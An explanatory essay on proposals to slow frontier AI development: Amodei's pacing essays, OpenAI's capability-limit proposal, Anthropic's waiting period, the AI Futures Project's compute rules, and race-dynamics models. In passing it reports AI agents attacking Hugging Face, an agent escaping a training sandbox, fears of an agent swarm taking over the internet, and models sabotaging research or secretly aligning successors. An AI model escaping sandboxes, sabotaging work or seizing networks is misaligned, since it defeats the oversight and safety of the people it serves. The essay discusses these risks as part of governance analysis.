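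Reactions collected in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* show that many supporters had modest aims. Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. That rate could still be too fast for governments that wait for alarming evidence before they start building the capacity to respond, so this mild form of pacing depends heavily on advance preparation.

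In June, Amodei had wanted rules for the dangers already emerging, but his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

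He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each AI company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the essay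 within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

On November 30, Amodei outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and rests on five principles, which Parekh summarizes:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
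- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Legal thresholds on how far capabilities can get ahead of safety would control relative speed most directly. If regulators could measure both, they could enforce the limit however fast either advanced. But researchers still lack a measure of alignment progress.

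Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's whole approach. The company tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, but Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz believes those practices are far from adequate, and if so, they don't justify the extra speed.

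OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

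### How much difference two weeks makes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already slowed down a little. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

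Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately, which gives them a small head start. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the two weeks pitifully inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h but now thinks the figure is 85, and he believes the only safe response is to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous AI. Fourteen days for each generation would add 84 days, while the legal version would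 add 360 to 540.

The effect on speed depends on how quickly the generations follow one another. If a generation normally takes g days and all capabilities research stops for a wait of w days, research continues at g/(g + w) of its full speed:

| Days per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 10% | 7% |
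| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is fairly slow and a very large effect during an explosion. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects fully automated research to produce, at least every 24 hours, a leap that now takes three to six months. A two-week wait would cut that rate by 93%. But the table gives the largest possible slowdown, since companies can keep working with their older models during the wait. Someone also has to decide which new models are capable enough to trigger it.

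### Four ways to slow the leading American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains the most detailed plans. The group wrote it in about a week after the open letter and calls it tentative. It gives four options, and the group would generally start with the simplest.

The simplest way to slow capabilities is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training new models. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose this today with little setup. The rule has loopholes, because companies could generate training data beforehand and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. A pause would give governments more time, but unless the rule made an exception for safety experiments, alignment researchers would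 be limited to work that doesn't need large experiments.

A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares for how companies use their computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Auditors working inside the companies would check the shares and make sure that no "customer" was generating training data and sending it back.

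A company could label its capabilities research as safety research, and much research is both. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether the company has published the work instead of judging what kind of work it is. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give a company an advantage worth $25 million if only that company knew the result. Keeping the result secret earns the company $15 million. If it has to publish the result and the code, rivals can use them too, so the advantage disappears and the company loses its $10 million. It therefore has little reason to do capabilities research with computing power reserved for safety.

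Publication also has drawbacks. A company won't want to run safety experiments on its latest production code if it has to reveal that code, so it may study less relevant systems instead. The AI Futures Project would allow approved exceptions, for instance for code that reveals a model's architecture. Publication would also give every competitor, including those in China, any capabilities results from the research. The group therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the rules work.

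Another rule would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, these would be about 10 points weaker than the newest models. At twice that pace they would be 21 points weaker, so this rule, like the waiting period, is more restrictive when progress is faster. It would also keep the newest systems from sabotaging research or secretly aligning their successors to themselves. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research, which would give governments an earlier look at what was coming.

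The AI Futures Project prefers a direct limit on risk, provided the government could carry it out well. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling of, for example, 1% a month. A company could stay under the ceiling by slowing down, monitoring its models more closely or switching to a safer but less efficient design. It could also go faster when it had strong evidence of safety.

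If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42%, close to the 40% that the AI Futures Project thinks regulation could achieve. If the same monthly limit applied for 30 months, the total would be 60%. Keeping it to 40% over the longer period would require a limit of about 0.57% a month for each company. A monthly limit therefore needs to be stricter when slower progress makes the dangerous period longer.

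### What each rule does to the three dates

To compare the rules, take the earlier case in which capabilities and alignment research both go twice as fast and governments react to alarming evidence. Dangerous AI arrives in year 5, but alignment and governance aren't ready until year 6. Suppose the government steps in at the start of year 4, when capabilities research has one year left and alignment research has two.

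To estimate the effect of the minimum shares, suppose the companies had been using 50% of their computing power for capabilities and 5% for safety, as in Gan's model, and that research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% for safety would also help capabilities as much as using another 5% for them directly. Capabilities research would then have the equivalent of 10% of computing power and would slow to 45% of its previous speed. Alignment research would become 2.2 times as fast, so its speed relative to capabilities research would rise fivefold.

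For the other rules, suppose that a year-long pause halves the speed of alignment research, and that a rule requiring researchers to use older models halves the speed of any research it covers.

| Rule | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment ready | Governance ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| One-year pause | Year 6 | Year 6.5 | Year 6 |
| Minimum shares | Year 6.2 | Year 4.9 | Year 6 |
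| Older models, safety research exempt | Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Older models, no exemption | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 6 |
| Risk limit | When assessors consider it safe enough | Year 6 | Year 6 |

Everything is ready in time under the minimum shares, and also under the older-model rule if safety researchers are exempt. Without the exemption, capabilities and safety research slow equally, the reverse of uniform compression. That gives governments the year they need but leaves alignment two years late instead of one. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research but would drop the exemption if companies abused it, and it suggests publication to prevent abuse.

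The pause achieves even less if companies build up computing power during it and use that to catch up afterwards. A net delay of about five months, as in Gan's scenario, would leave both alignment and governance late.

The risk limit delays dangerous AI until alignment is ready, but it doesn't guarantee governments enough time to prepare. If alignment were ready in year 4.5, assessors who considered only the risk of losing control might allow the system in year 5, a year before governments were ready to prevent its misuse. To avoid this, assessors would have to include coups and other misuse among the risks they limit.

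The AI Futures Project also worries that under the risk limit, companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power would apply to everyone equally and make favoritism easier to spot. The group is confident that aggressive pacing would be good by the time AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it would be good today, but all of them want to test moderate versions now.

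### The limit set by rivals

A company that stops capabilities work can directly delay dangerous AI by no more than its lead over the next company. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so giving up six weeks is a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic. But if another company would have built dangerous AI first, Anthropic's sacrifice may not delay it at all. Stopping can still help by leaving more time and staff for alignment research, or by making it easier for rivals to slow down too.

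If every American company slows down, the country's lead over China limits how long the slowdown can last. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead in raw capabilities at 4 to 8 months. But Chinese companies learn a lot by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so the group thinks they would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. A year is enough for the example above but less than the upper end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants.

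Together, the two estimates suggest how much the United States could slow down and still keep its lead. If Chinese companies would need 12 months to make 4 to 8 months' worth of American progress on their own, they would be working at one-third to two-thirds of the American pace. At the midpoint of that range, the United States could slow to half speed. This is probably too optimistic, because Chinese companies could still copy whatever American companies did produce. During a takeoff, a lead of a few months could also mean a far larger gap in capability than it does now.

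Slowing down might even protect America's lead over China. American companies can't yet reliably keep a determined foreign government from stealing their models. If they race to build superhuman AI before they can secure it, China might have the same AI almost immediately. A slower pace would give them time to improve security and would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy. This argument is strongest if companies use the time for security, as Anthropic says it is doing with its delay.

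In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that getting AGI first may not let a country completely dominate its rivals, who would still have nuclear weapons and could soon have AGI too. They also argue that racing makes war and misalignment more likely, so they expect cooperation to deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. But if the winner could permanently dominate everyone else, a government that distrusts its rival would have a much stronger reason to keep racing.

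### Why competitors cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. Each team values winning safely at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

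Suppose there are two teams, both know who is ahead, and the leader's capability is higher by d. The other team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d, which makes its gamble worth at most s − d. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore discourage the gamble by choosing

s = d/e

or complete safety if d is at least as large as e. If d is 0.2 and each team considers the other's victory as bad as a catastrophe (e = 1), the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If e is 0.4, it falls to 50%, and if e is 0.2 or less, it falls to zero.

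The model supports slowing everyone instead of just the leader. With e at 0.4, a rule that applied only to the leading company and halved its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 75%. Promises to share the benefits could help by lowering e, because the losers would have less to fear.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose e is 1 and each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If both know everything, it averages 67%, because teams that find themselves in a close race take more risks. Inspectors and shared capability scores could have the same effect. But the model leaves out enforceable agreements, which inspectors could make possible. Inspectors could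 also report to a regulator without telling companies how their rivals were doing.

Whether companies need an agreement depends on how dangerous they think AI is. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, also quoted by Mowshowitz, denies that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whether or not the others stop. He argues that the danger is now great enough for a company to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

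A simple example shows when each view would be right. Suppose two companies each value winning at 1, losing safely to the other at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. Each company that continues adds a separate risk, r, of catastrophe. If both continue, or both stop until continuing is safe, they have equal chances of winning. If only one continues, it wins unless there is a catastrophe.

- If r is below 25%, each company does better by continuing, although both would be better off if both stopped. They need an agreement with penalties.
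- If r is between 25% and 33%, each prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues. They mostly need a way to verify that both have stopped.
- If r is above 33%, each does better by stopping even if the other continues.

Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, only a high risk keeps companies from racing forever. In reality, companies disagree about the risk, and the one with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to continue, even if the others' fears are justified. So voluntary restraint works best in the most dangerous situations, and only if every company recognizes the danger.

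### Competition law and self-regulation

Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree among themselves to slow down, because rivals that jointly delay better products look a lot like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

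Hammond proposes using a provision of the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government organize industry for national security. Companies could then share safety practices, pay for outside tests and coordinate delays under narrow exemptions from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies could also use the arrangement to protect their profits or keep out new competitors. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another, but passing it would take longer than getting a handful of executives to agree.

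Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, doesn't think those executives should set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. His newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei's concern wasn't enough to make him delay the sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between independent evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators invited by a company can't punish it.

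Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar complaint in an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each company had promised to stop or delay development under certain conditions. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its ability to build stronger models outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Sanders argued that it was time to keep those promises and demanded a pause. The companies continued development, and nobody outside them had the power to decide whether they had met their own conditions.

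Amodei's November essay answers part of this criticism, because in it he calls for a law that could block both training and release. He also wants states to keep the power to pass stricter laws in most areas, and people to keep the right to sue companies for harm caused by negligence. But Congress hasn't passed such a law, and until it does, Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it likes. The company describes its voluntary steps as experiments.

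### Bringing China in

Only an agreement that includes China could allow a slowdown of much more than a year. The AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement could allow one of several years, and potentially decades. It hopes that American restraint might persuade China to regulate as well, since China also wants AI to be safe. If China did not regulate and was about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again.

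After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The incident channel could give both governments evidence sooner, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

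An international agreement to slow down would be much harder to verify than compliance with an American law, because a government can hide data centers or tamper with monitoring equipment in ways that a company probably couldn't. Inspectors would therefore need more access and more secure hardware. The hardware overhang from a long agreement would also make its collapse more dangerous. The AI Futures Project proposes giving each side a way to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement fails. If the monitoring equipment isn't ready when governments urgently need an agreement, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips until inspectors had a better way to check how the chips were being used.
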